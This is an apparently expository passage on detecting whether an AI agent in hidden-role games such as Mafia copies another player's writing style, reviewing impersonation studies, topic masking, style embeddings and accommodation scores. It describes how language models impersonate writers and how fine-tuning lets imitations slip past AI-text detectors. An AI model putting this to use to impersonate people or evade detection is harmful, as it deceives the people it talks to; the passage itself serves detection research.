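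Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, used material closer to game chat. Their three collections contained company emails by 76 people, text messages and online chats by 46 people, and posts by 60 Twitter users. They gave GPT-4o samples of a target's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text as the target would have written it. Every imitation within a collection started from the same text, so differences in content couldn't explain why some came closer to the target's style than others.

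GPT-4o was given four kinds of prompt. The first was a one-sentence instruction. The second had it write detailed instructions for itself and then follow them. The third gave it the role of a mimicry specialist and a checklist that included punctuation, rare words and misspellings. The fourth had it propose three plans, vote on them, write five drafts from the winning plan and vote again.

Six authorship verification methods then scored the imitations. Each produced a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the target wrote the text than if someone else did. A positive ratio favours the target, a negative one favours someone else, and one near zero favours neither. The great majority of the ratios were negative in all three collections, though those from AdHominem, a neural network, were often close to zero. The elaborate prompts had no consistent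 advantage over the single-sentence prompt. Tweets were the easiest imitations to reject and emails the hardest.

Some methods even rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for imitations, and that of n-gram tracing, which looks for recurring strings of characters, was 40% higher. An increase of 69% is only possible if LUAR had rejected fewer than 60% of the genuine texts by other people. So it was rather poor at telling these email writers apart, and it must have been reacting to something else in GPT-4o's versions. (Two methods, LambdaG and the ranking-based impostors method, did slightly worse on imitations than on human texts.)

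### Too many different words

Part of the answer seems to be vocabulary. Zeng and Nini cut all the texts to the same length and compared how varied their wording was. The simplest of their three measures, the type–token ratio, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "i think blue, i think we vote blue" has eight words but only five different ones, which gives 0.63. "Blue seems suspicious, perhaps everyone should vote accordingly" has eight different words out of eight, which gives 1. Their second measure is entropy,

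$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the text that consists of the word w. It expresses how hard it is to guess a word picked at random from the text, and comes to 2.25 bits for the first message and 3 bits for the second. The third is the size of the text after a program has compressed it, which is smaller when the text repeats itself.

On all three measures and in all three collections, GPT-4o's imitations were more varied than the target's own writing. People tend to reuse favourite words and constructions. GPT-4o copied some of a writer's features but didn't repeat itself the way the writer did, which would explain why n-gram tracing detected its imitations. Zeng and Nini suspect that the neural methods react to the same machine-like quality, but they can't inspect the networks to confirm this. They used GPT-4o's default randomness settings, and other settings might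 change the result. Each collection also had only one text to rewrite, so an unusually varied text would have affected every imitation in that collection, though this is unlikely to have happened in all three.

Gupta and Ishihara found similar results with newer models. Every model except Gemini repeated the samples less than the reviewers repeated themselves. These models' average highest Jaccard scores were below 0.3 even under the simple prompt, which didn't forbid copying. The comparison is a little uneven because the reviewers' score came from matching three reviews against three, while each imitation was a single review with fewer chances of a match.

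Excess variety is a sign that a machine has failed to write like a person. It could help show that a message attributed to a human player came from a model, but it doesn't show whom the model was copying, and it may not distinguish between players in a game where all of them are agents. It also may not appear in game chat. The agent that Eckhaus and colleagues tested repeated whole messages about twice as often as the human players did (1.00 against 0.44 per game, with wide variation), though it ran on a small model, which may be more prone to repetition.

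### Training on the writer's texts

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Zeng and Nini tested only prompting. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) report in *Beating the Style Detector* that the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 closed 71–75% of the gap in style to the real author. Stronger attempts at impersonation have succeeded far more often than Zeng and Nini's. Gupta and Ishihara cite a study by Alperin and colleagues in which impersonation succeeded in up to 78% of cases.

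*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning in live conversation. Participants chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then judged whether they had been talking to a human. The prompted models worked from a sample of 15 to 38 messages. The best of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed as human in 25% of its chats, while GPT-4o passed in 5%. The prompted models tended to sound too polished and enthusiastic, although Claude picked up abbreviations, casual phrasing and emoji. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a much smaller model, passed in 44% of its chats after fine-tuning on the person's message history. Judges also doubted real people, who passed only 71% of the time.

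The fine-tuned model could also look up facts about the person's life, but it still passed in 42% of chats without this help, so most of its success seems to have come from the training on messages. A version trained on 500 examples did about as well as Claude. Even 500 examples is far more than one game supplies. In the Mafia games that Eckhaus and colleagues ran, all the players together sent about 122 messages per game, so Ana's designer would need logs from many of Carla's games. This is feasible if Carla plays regularly on a site that keeps its logs. It is easier if Carla is an agent running on a public model, because anyone can generate as many samples from that model as they like.

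Fine-tuning a model on someone's writing doesn't necessarily make it copy their sentences. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of 30 living authors and had it write new excerpts from descriptions of content. The excerpts shared little wording with the originals. But the researchers compared each excerpt only with the passage it was based on, so they would have missed sentences copied from elsewhere in the books.

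Fine-tuning can also remove much of what makes a text look machine-written. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), the detection tool Pangram classified 97% of the texts from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The texts were literary excerpts, which are much longer and more carefully written than game chat. If the result carries over to game chat, a detector trained to spot prompted imitation would miss a fine-tuned copier.

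### Standing out among human players

A model that joins human players has to match how people write in games before it can sound like a particular player. This can be hard in Avalon, a hidden-role game for five to ten players. Teams go on missions, and any secret spy on a team can make its mission fail. The honest players form the resistance. One of them, Merlin, knows who the spies are but must hide this, because the spies can still win at the end by identifying him.

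West and Fendt (2025) open *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* with three messages that language models wrote in earlier Avalon studies. One begins "It's important to maintain a strong team dynamic". West and Fendt think such messages are easy to recognize because, though clear, they are too formal and lack nuance, and they doubt that many people would write like this during a game. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether players could pick the messages out.

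The bots actually tested were much simpler, filling in about 100 prepared templates such as "X is resistance" with players' names. Thirty students each played three games with these bots, and 87% agreed that a human player could reasonably have produced the lines. Rude lines such as "reject this trash" were especially popular. The students knew they were playing with bots, and the test included no human-written lines for comparison. The result shows that short, blunt, repetitive messages seem plausible in this setting, but not that the bots would go unnoticed among people.

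The bots also show how a deceptive agent can match the group without copying anyone. Each bot starts with a probability estimate for every possible arrangement of roles (60 in a five-player game). It rules out the arrangements in which it is a spy and chooses a line that fits the rest. Spies and Merlin follow the same procedure as ordinary members of the resistance, so they too talk as if they had no secret knowledge. All the bots also use the same templates, so a detector would find hardly any difference in phrasing between the two sides.

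Eckhaus and colleagues measured whether people notice an agent among them in 21 Mafia games, each with one agent. The human players knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The agent's prompt asked for short, informal messages with slang, but its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for the humans. A classifier separated the agent's messages from the humans' with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed messages and no false alarms. The researchers don't mention using separate test data, so this score may be too high.

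After the games, 59.6% of the human players correctly named the agent. With about seven other players to choose from, guessing would succeed only about 15% of the time, so the players noticed a good deal. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that people struggle to detect the agent. The players may have noticed something other than style. In *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), human Werewolf players all said that the language models were easy to recognize because they kept urging others to give more information instead of analysing the game. An agent could give itself away like this even if it copied a player's punctuation perfectly.

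### How close a copier needs to come

In other ways, imitation is easier in a game than in these experiments. Ana posts under her own name, so she only has to seem familiar to players who may have known Carla's writing for a few minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations of a person's messages failed with that person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Most players in an online game are presumably closer to strangers than to acquaintances.

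Wellyanto and colleagues built a model-based system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages. The author's friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden participants and had to say which was the author. When the participants were the system and a friend pretending to be the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the participants were the system and the real author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, but with so few rounds only a large difference would have shown up, so the experiment doesn't establish that the system was as convincing as the author.

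Short messages make both copying and detection harder. Gupta and Ishihara's models read about 2,100 words before each imitation, while a human Mafia player writes only a few dozen in a whole game. With so little text, Carla's style consists of features like message length, capitals, slang and punctuation. These are also the easiest features to copy, as the abbreviations and emoji in Claude's chats suggest. Waiting for more of Carla's messages may not improve the imitation much. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggle to imitate everyday writers from samples, and that adding samples brings limited gains. None of these experiments tested whether sounding like Carla wins Ana votes.

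The target may also be a model. None of these experiments had one model imitate another, but *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) shows how alike texts by the same model can be. Two models, Qwen 3 and GLM-4, imitated human bloggers, and LUAR measured similarity, with higher scores for texts that are more alike. Real posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. Qwen's imitations scored only about 0.5 against their target bloggers, whether it worked from samples or a description, but its imitations of two different bloggers scored 0.858 against each other. So if Ana and Carla both run on Qwen, their messages could be more alike than one person's posts usually are, before either has copied anything.

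Texts by Qwen and GLM scored 0.753 against each other, almost the same as two sets of posts by one person. LUAR was trained on human writing, so a cut-off chosen for people could class two different models as the same author. Other evidence suggests that the differences between models are still detectable. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to identify which of their six models, or a human, had written a review, and the classifiers were right about 87% of the time, even when they used only word counts.

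Prompts do change a model's style, but within a narrow range. When LUAR compared Qwen's imitations with one another, it gave two imitations of the same blogger a higher score than imitations of different bloggers about 92% of the time. Shared topics may explain some of this, since imitations of one blogger also covered that blogger's subjects. But the result suggests that when Ana starts copying Carla, her messages may become measurably different from her earlier ones, even if they never come close to Carla's.

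## Measuring style apart from content

If Ana starts copying Carla, her phrasing changes, but her topics also change as the game goes on. A detector needs measures that respond to the change in phrasing but not to the change in topic, and no known measure does this completely. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey updated in September 2026, argues that no feature of writing is free of topic by itself. How much topic affects a comparison also depends on how a program encodes and scores the feature. It therefore makes sense to remove as much content as possible before measuring, and to check afterwards how much still affects the results.

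### Preparing the messages

A detector first gathers what a player has posted so far. It should leave out anything the player didn't compose, such as quoted messages or phrases the game software fills in. It then removes or replaces players' names, room names and game terms like "vent" and "seer". Most of these can go on a list before the game starts.

Careless cleaning also removes style. Zeng and Nini deleted emojis from their text messages and tweets, shortened stretched-out words and converted the tweets to lower case. This made the texts more uniform, but when messages are only a few words long, capitals and emojis may be much of what distinguishes one player from another.

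Some typing habits come from the device. In a study that Wang reviews, Overdorf and Greenstadt found that the distance between a person's phone tweets and computer tweets was about 1.4 times the distance among their phone tweets. A player who switched devices might therefore seem to have changed style.

### Counting words, characters and word classes

The simplest measure is how often each function word occurs per 100 words. In one experiment that Wang describes, eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts on set topics. A program using the rates of 60 function words correctly identified which of two students had written a text in 81.5% of cases. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, it was right in 88.1% of cases.

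Function-word rates don't capture word order or spelling, and they vary with topic. Mikros and Argiri studied two Greek journalists who wrote about both culture and politics, and found that the rates of four of ten common function words depended significantly on topic. In Among Us, players use "I", "was" and "in" more often whenever they give an alibi.

Character sequences cover spelling and punctuation. For example, a program that slides a three-character window along "sus.." records "sus", "us." and "s..". These sequences capture word endings, emoticons and habits like the double dot, but also pieces of content words, such as "Ele" and "lec" from "Electrical".

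Sapkota and colleagues sorted three-character sequences by where they fall in or around a word. When the training and test texts came from the same domain, sequences from inside words were among the most useful (61.0% accuracy) and those with a punctuation mark in the middle were the least (12.4%). In another collection, where the training and test texts came from different domains, the punctuation sequences did best (46.1%). The two collections differ in other ways too, but the reversal suggests that some of the accuracy in the first test came from recognizing topics.

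Counting punctuation marks doesn't show how a writer uses them. Zeng and Nini recount the case of a man who murdered his wife and then wrote emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists still recognized the imitation, because he put the semicolons in different grammatical positions than she did.

Part-of-speech patterns can capture differences in style. A program labels each word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on, then counts sequences of labels. "He ran to Storage" and "she hid behind Red" both become pronoun, verb, preposition, name. These patterns describe sentence form but miss the choice between "eject" and "vote out", and the program may mislabel slang. The patterns also haven't proved reliably better than function words when the subject changes. Menon and Choi found that, for nineteenth-century prose,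 a list of function words worked better than three-label sequences when the training and test texts came from different domains.

### Masking the topic

A detector can hide a text's content and count what is left, instead of choosing features that avoid content. TextDistortion, a method by Stamatatos, keeps the k most frequent English words. It replaces each remaining word with an asterisk and each run of digits with a single hash sign. A variant uses one asterisk per letter, which preserves word length. Both versions keep punctuation.

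Choosing k is difficult because a low value removes words that carry style, while a high one leaves topic words in. Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, chose 170, where grammatical words on the list outnumber topic words by the widest margin. Higher values made authorship verification more accurate but left words such as "system" and "data" unmasked, so the improvement may have come from recognizing topics.

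The POSNoise method keeps words according to their grammatical role. It first labels every word with its word class. It then keeps punctuation, interjections, and everything on a prepared list of pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, contractions, general adverbs such as "just", and linking phrases such as "of course". It replaces every other word with a symbol for its class.

Suppose a player writes: "I was in Electrical and Red faked the wires, so vote Red." If the program labels every word correctly, POSNoise treats the message like this:

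| Part of the message | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I, was, in, and, the, so | grammatical words | kept |
| Electrical, Red, Red | proper nouns | § |
| faked, vote | verbs | Ø |
| wires | noun | # |
| comma, full stop | punctuation | kept |

The result is `I was in § and § Ø the #, so Ø §.` TextDistortion with k = 170 would give `I was in * and * * the *, so * *.`, which doesn't show which words were verbs and which were names.

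POSNoise produces exactly the same output for another player's message, "I was in Storage and Blue sabotaged the lights, so eject Blue". The method is meant to do this, but it also removes some style, including any preference for "eject" over "vote". If a player types the colour name "red" without a capital, the program may tag it as an adjective and use a different symbol, so a habit of capitalization would look like a difference in grammar.

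Halvani and Graner tested the two methods with six verification programs on seven collections of texts. POSNoise was more accurate in 34 of the 42 comparisons, by up to 10%. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) also uses POSNoise to prepare texts for LambdaG, one of the verification methods that Zeng and Nini tested.

One of Halvani and Graner's collections consisted of chat logs full of slang, which seem similar to game chat. But they had discarded every line with fewer than five tokens (words or punctuation marks) or 20 characters, so a line like "who are we voting", with four words and 17 characters, would have been excluded.

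### Comparing two players

Once each player has a list of numbers, the detector can calculate how far apart two lists are. Suppose it tracks only "I", "the" and "so". Carla uses them 6, 2 and 3 times per 100 words, while Ana's rates in the first meeting are 2, 6 and 3. The cosine distance between them is

$$1 - \frac{6\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 6 + 3\cdot 3}{\sqrt{6^2+2^2+3^2}\,\sqrt{2^2+6^2+3^2}} = 1 - \frac{33}{7\cdot 7} \approx 0.33$$

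If Ana's rates in a later meeting are 6, 3 and 2, the top of the fraction becomes 48 and the distance falls to 0.02. Her use of these three words is now almost the same as Carla's.

Cosine distance depends only on the proportions within each list. A player with rates of 12, 4 and 6 would be at distance 0 from Carla despite using all three words twice as often. With a longer list, a few very common words would also dominate the result. Burrows's Delta, a classic measure in authorship research, avoids this by first converting each rate to the number of standard deviations above or below the average for a group of writers. It then averages the differences between the two texts, so a rare word counts as much as a common one.

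### Networks trained to recognize authors

Style embeddings such as LUAR use learned features instead of hand-picked ones. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) describes LUAR networks trained on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction. The input is a collection of texts by one author. During training, LUAR takes an excerpt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of up to 16 texts, converts each excerpt into numbers and combines the results into a single list of 512 numbers.

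The training is contrastive, which means that the network learns from comparisons between authors. Each step uses 256 collections, two from each of 128 authors. If i and j are two collections by one author, training adjusts the network to increase

$$\log \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

Here z is a collection's list of numbers scaled to length 1, so $z_i\cdot z_j$ is the cosine similarity of i and j (1 minus their distance), and k runs over the other 255 collections. The value is highest when i is much closer to j than to anything by another author. Rivera Soto and colleagues set τ to 0.01, which makes small differences count heavily. If j's similarity to i is 0.05 higher than another collection's, j gets $e^5$, or about 148, times that collection's weight in the formula. Over many steps, texts by the same author move closer together and texts by different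 authors move apart.

STAR follows the same principle. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023) describes STAR's training data as a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts, blogs and Project Gutenberg books.

These embeddings work well on long texts. Before its imitation tests, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* compared several of them on pairs of 700-word reviews, where no reviewer had written twice about the same type of product. It measured AUC, the probability that a random pair by one author is closer than a random pair by two authors, so guessing scores 0.5. The best version of LUAR reached 0.96 and STAR reached 0.94. Their best cut-offs differed (0.26 and 0.20), so distances from different embeddings can't be compared directly.

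The networks can perform much worse on a kind of text they weren't trained on. Rivera Soto and colleagues had them search a large pool for more writing by a given Reddit user. The network trained on Reddit placed the right author among its top eight candidates 65.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the one trained on Amazon reviews. The gap was much smaller when they searched Amazon reviews, where the Reddit-trained network scored 68.9% and the Amazon-trained one 82.5%. The researchers think Reddit's wider range of topics helped, because a network can't rely as much on subject matter when the same people write about many things. Neither LUAR nor STAR was trained on game chat.

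### How content gets back in

Two crewmates who find the same body will both write about the body, the room and whoever was nearby. Masking removes those words, but the remaining text still partly reflects what the players are doing. Almost anyone giving an alibi will write `I was in §`. A seer's report also keeps its usual wording. "I checked Bruno and he is a wolf." becomes `I Ø § and he is a #.`, so two players who both claim to be the seer will still look alike.

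Embeddings can also mix topic with style, because contrastive training rewards any feature that helps to recognize an author. Words about fishing, for example, help to identify someone who writes mostly about fishing. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much this matters on Reddit. Each training example contained a post, another post by the same author and a post by someone else. In one version the third post was chosen at random, and in another it came from the same conversation as the first, so the two were presumably about the same topic.

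The network trained on random posts reached an AUC of 0.79 when the different-author pairs in the test were also random, but only 0.58 when those pairs came from the same conversation. The network trained on same-conversation posts scored 0.71 on the random pairs, where topic was a useful clue, and 0.69 on the same-conversation pairs, where it wasn't. Topic isn't a useful clue in a meeting either, because the players are all in the same conversation.

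To see what this network had learned, Wegmann and colleagues sorted about 15,000 posts into seven clusters by their embeddings. In one cluster, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark. Another contained most of the posts with "i" for "I" and "didnt" for "didn't". In a third, most posts had curly instead of straight apostrophes, which may depend more on the writer's keyboard than on the writer's style.

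Wegmann and colleagues also devised a test that sets style against content. In a game version, the network would be given "r u sure it was red??" and choose the closer match from "Are you sure it was Red?" and "where r u guys going??". The second is correct because it has the same style. Guessing would be right half the time, but an ordinary language network that they hadn't trained on authors was right only 5% of the time, because it nearly always chose the sentence with the same meaning. Same-conversation training raised this to 42%. The improvement was mostly in telling formal from informal sentences, where the network was right 69% of the time. For contractions, such as "didn't" for "did not", it was right just 4% of the time.

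The test is harsh because the wrong answer shares most of its words with the original sentence. But the situation is plausible, since players in a meeting do repeat one another's accusations almost word for word.

Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, point out that the Reddit training examples didn't control content very well. In one, both posts by the same author praise a Spider-Man game and the other person's post is about something else, so the network could still learn from the topic. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences with the same meaning that differ in one of 40 features, such as contractions, emojis or active voice. They trained their network, StyleDistance, on these pairs and the Reddit examples. On a slightly extended version of the test, it scored 29%, compared with 22% for Wegmann and colleagues' network and 3% for LUAR.

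Another approach is to mask content words in the training texts. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) masks varying shares of them and compares the resulting networks with one trained on the full text, to test how well they recognize authors without the topic.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 40 models. One part uses pairs of passages from multi-author documents, grouped by how much the topic reveals about authorship. In the hard group, topic reveals nothing. The table gives AUC for four embeddings, including CISR, which is *STEB*'s name for Wegmann and colleagues' network.

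| Embedding | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| LUAR | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| CISR | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| StyleDistance | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

LUAR and STAR score highest when topic is a useful cue, but they fall behind CISR and StyleDistance when it isn't. The hard column is the relevant one for a game, and even its best score is modest. Plain function-word counts don't solve the problem either. They scored 0.61 on a wider set of verification tasks in *STEB*, compared with 0.72 for LUAR.

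One could also ask a language model to judge style directly. In a small search task, LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so only 59% of the time. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to separate style from content.

### Checking a measure on game logs

None of these results comes from a hidden-role game, so anyone building a detector should test the chosen measure on logs from such games. A suitable test sets style against content, much as Wegmann and colleagues did, by comparing pairs of messages by one player about different events with pairs by two players about the same event. If the measure mostly tracks style, it should rate the same-player pairs as more similar. An AUC near 0.5 or below would mean that content affects the measure at least as much as style does.

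The two players in a pair should come from separate games, because players in the same game can adopt each other's style, and that similarity would look like leaking content. Two crewmates who each find a body in Electrical, but in different games, would make a suitable pair. All the players should also have the same role, so that role vocabulary doesn't distort the result. The check won't work if every player is an agent running on the same model with the same prompt, since there may be no individual styles to find.

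Research on telephone conversations offers some evidence that style can be measured apart from content. In a study by Aggazzotti and Smith that Wang reviews, a set of interpretable features distinguished speakers with an AUC of 0.86. The AUC fell by only 0.03 when the same-speaker pairs came from different conversations and the different-speaker pairs shared a topic.

A related check is whether the features can predict the topic. Mikros and Argiri's full set of features identified the topic of the Greek articles 79.5% of the time. After they cut the set to 22 features that didn't vary with topic, this dropped to 49%, which is chance, while accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%. Telling two journalists apart is easy, but the same selection could be made with game logs, keeping features that distinguish players and dropping those that predict the room or the role.

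### How much text is enough

Short texts make rates unreliable. Suppose Carla's long-run rate for "I" is 6%. In the 45 words that a human Mafia player typically writes per game, she would use it between two and three times on average, and chance alone gives the measured rate a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Ana's 2% and Carla's 6% would then be hard to tell apart. In the 3,000 words that an agent writes, the standard error is only about 0.4 points. (This treats each word as an independent draw, which is a simplification.)

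The amount of text needed to identify an author by style depends on the task. For attributing English novels, Eder found that reliable results took about 5,000 words, and that more than 60% of attributions were wrong at 1,000 words. Verification, which tests whether two texts share an author, can work with less. On a 2026 German benchmark that Wang cites, F1 scores rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to almost 1 at 900. The 0.78 is a modest result, because always answering "same author" would score 0.67 if half the pairs shared an author.

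When Halvani and colleagues cut texts to 250 characters, or about 45 words, one authorship verification method's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73 on a measure similar to accuracy, and another's fell from 0.92 to 0.51.

Cutting up long documents only roughly imitates chat, because people write differently in short messages. Studies of real short messages usually pool many of them. In their collection of text messages and online chats, Zeng and Nini kept only people with at least 1,000 tokens. For Twitter, they used 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 of disputed writing per person. An agent in Kao and colleagues' Mafia games reaches 500 words in about five messages, while a human player would need around eleven games to write that much.

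More reference text makes it easier to identify an author, even if each message is short. Shrestha and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 50 authors wrote a tweet. It was right 54.2% of the time when it had 50 tweets from each author and 76.1% when it had 1,000. Logs of Carla's earlier games would therefore be valuable.

Pooling messages on different subjects also helps because the effects of individual topics partly cancel out. Sapkota and colleagues trained on either one topic or several, using the same amount of text, and then tested on a new topic. Training on several topics worked better in all 24 comparisons. A profile of Carla should therefore draw on several meetings rather than one long argument about Electrical.

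But pooling hides the change that a detector of copying has to find. In the earlier example, Ana's distance from Carla fell from 0.33 to 0.02. If she wrote the same number of words in both meetings, her pooled rates are 4, 4.5 and 2.5, and her distance is 0.11. A player who wrote at those rates in both meetings would get the same distance. How a program handles long texts can also change which embedding performs best. On one set of non-English texts, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that a multilingual embedding came first when they cut off long texts, but StyleDistance and CISR did best when they split the texts into chunks and averaged the chunks' embeddings.

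For agents, dividing the messages into blocks is a reasonable compromise. Each agent in Kao and colleagues' games posted about 27 messages, enough for five successive blocks of about 550 words each. A detector can measure each block's distance from Carla's style and look for a trend, though measurements from blocks of that size are still noisy. A human player's seven or eight short messages are too few to divide.

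## Telling deliberate copying from ordinary similarity

Suppose a detector divides Ana's messages into blocks and finds that each block is closer to Carla's style than the one before. This could be copying, but many honest players also write more alike as a game goes on. The detector therefore needs a baseline for normal similarity before it can classify any similarity as copying. Distinguishing the two is the hardest part of the problem, and some popular measures of similarity can't help with it.

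### Why honest players write alike

The best-documented reason is accommodation, which affects people's posture, pauses and sentence length as well as their choice of words. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, tested whether this also happens on Twitter, where a reply may come hours later and tweets were then limited to 140 characters. They collected 215,000 conversations between 2,200 pairs of users and examined 14 classes of words that have little to do with topic, such as articles, negations and hedges. For every class except "you" and related words, a user was more likely than usual to use a word from the class when replying to a tweet that contained one. Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016), in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, found the effect for all 14 classes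 in a different collection of tweets.

Shin and Doyle report in *Alignment, Acceptance, and Rejection of Group Identities in Online Political Discourse* that people nearly always converge, but that Twitter users from antagonistic groups diverge in their use of pronouns that mark group identity. Two Mafia players who keep accusing each other might do the same with "we" and "they". The normal level of similarity between two players may therefore depend on how well they are getting on.

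How much players adapt to each other may also depend on their standing in the group. Studies of interviews and jury trials have generally found that the less powerful speaker adapts more. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues saw almost no sign of this on Twitter, where no correlation between adaptation and features such as follower counts exceeded 0.15. Doyle and colleagues detected an effect of power there with a more sensitive measure. If everyone trusts Carla, honest players will probably adapt to her most, and she is also the player a deceiver would most want to copy, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

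Two players may write alike before either has adapted to the other. If they come from the same online community, for example, both may write "sus" and skip capitals. Doyle and colleagues call this homophily and use a speed-dating study to show how it can mislead. The study found that couples with similar word use were more likely to want to meet again, but it didn't measure how similar their language was outside the date, so the similarity may have come from shared backgrounds. Players also share a topic and the game's stock phrases, and masking removes only part of the resulting similarity.

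Language agents that run on the same model may also write alike from the start, as Sawant's results suggest. If all seven players in a game run on the same model with the same prompt, every pair will probably look similar, and copying can't raise their similarity scores much further. If only Ana and Carla share a model, that pair will stand out from their first messages. Two mafia members may also sound alike because their prompts give them similar instructions.

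Agents may also accommodate to each other's style, since they tend to continue a transcript in the style it already has. But the Twitter studies measured people, and there is no good reason to expect agents to drift at the same rate. A detector for agents therefore needs a baseline from honest agents, preferably ones running on the same models as the agents being tested.

### A score for how alike two speakers are

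Psychologists often measure similarity with language style matching. Richardson, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Language Style Matching and Police Interrogation Outcomes*, calculate it for nine classes of function words, including articles, negations, prepositions and personal pronouns. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the percentages of two speakers' words that belong to one class, the score for that class is

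$$1 - \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{p_1 + p_2 + 0.0001}$$

The 0.0001 only prevents division by zero. The overall score is the average over the nine classes, and 1 means identical rates.

Suppose articles make up 6% of Carla's words and 4% of Ana's. The difference is 2 and the sum is 10, so the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. The score rises to 1 if Ana increases her rate to 6%, or if Carla drops to 4% and Ana changes nothing. Because the formula is symmetric, it can't show who changed, or whether anyone did. Two strangers who have never spoken to each other also score 1 if they both happen to use 6% articles.

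Doyle and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a player uses a word class whenever the other player has just avoided it and avoids it whenever the other has just used it. This is the opposite of accommodation. But if the other player uses the class in half of their messages, both players have a rate of one half, and a version of the score based on shares of messages comes out close to 1.

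Doyle and colleagues also simulated 500 pairs of speakers who all had the same underlying habits, and varied how strongly the replier adapted to the other's last message. The style-matching score was highest when the replier didn't adapt, because any adaptation moved the replier away from a rate the two already shared. They conclude that the score measures how similar speakers are to begin with. The simulation somewhat understates how well the score picks up adaptation, since real speakers usually start out different. If Ana starts at 4% and moves towards Carla's 6%, the score goes up. The score is a reasonable measure of similarity, and is misleading only when read as a measure of influence.

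The formula is also unreliable for short messages. It gives a perfect 1 if neither of two messages contains an article, and almost 0 if only one does. Human Mafia messages are so short that a score calculated message by message would mostly jump between these extremes.

Richardson and colleagues warn against interpreting the absolute level of the score. Earlier studies found averages of 0.77 for romantic partners and 0.88 for groups rated as highly cohesive, but this difference doesn't show that the groups were closer than the couples. A score is useful only when compared with others from the same setting.

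In their own data, the overall score missed a difference in who matched whom. They analysed 64 Canadian police interrogations, 25 of which contained a confession, and left out everything said after a confession. The average score was 0.85 with a confession and 0.86 without, which is not a reliable difference. They then scored the transcripts turn by turn, first pairing each of the interrogator's utterances with the suspect's answer, then pairing each answer with the interrogator's next utterance. Suspects who went on to confess matched the interrogators more than the interrogators matched them, but there was no such imbalance in interrogations without a confession.

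Pairing utterances in both directions is a good idea for game logs too. Both sets of pairs contain almost the same utterances, so general similarity between the speakers affects them about equally, and most of the difference must come from the order. But the order doesn't show why a speaker matches. Richardson and colleagues point out that matching may have led suspects to cooperate, or that suspects who already wanted to confess may have begun to match.

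### A score for who follows whom

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues built the order of messages into their measure. For a style feature C, the accommodation of player b to player a is

$$\text{Acc}_{(a,b)}(C) = P(b \text{ shows } C \mid b \text{ replies to } a,\ a \text{ showed } C) - P(b \text{ shows } C \mid b \text{ replies to } a)$$

It is the chance that b's reply shows the feature when a's message did, minus the overall chance that b's replies to a show it.

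Suppose Ana replies to Carla 40 times, and 20 of the messages she answers contain a hedge such as "maybe". Ana hedges in 10 of her replies to those messages and in 4 of her replies to the others. Her chance of hedging after Carla hedged is 10/20, or 0.50, and her chance across all her replies is 14/40, or 0.35. Her accommodation to Carla is the difference, 0.15. The contrary player in Doyle's example, who got a near-perfect score for style matching, gets −0.5 on this measure.

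Subtracting the usual chance removes similarity that was there all along. If Ana and Carla both hedge a lot because they come from the same community or run on the same model, this shared habit raises both terms equally and cancels out. But the subtraction doesn't remove similarity caused by the current topic. When Carla gives her alibi ("I was in Storage"), Ana is likely to answer with her own, and both messages will contain "I".

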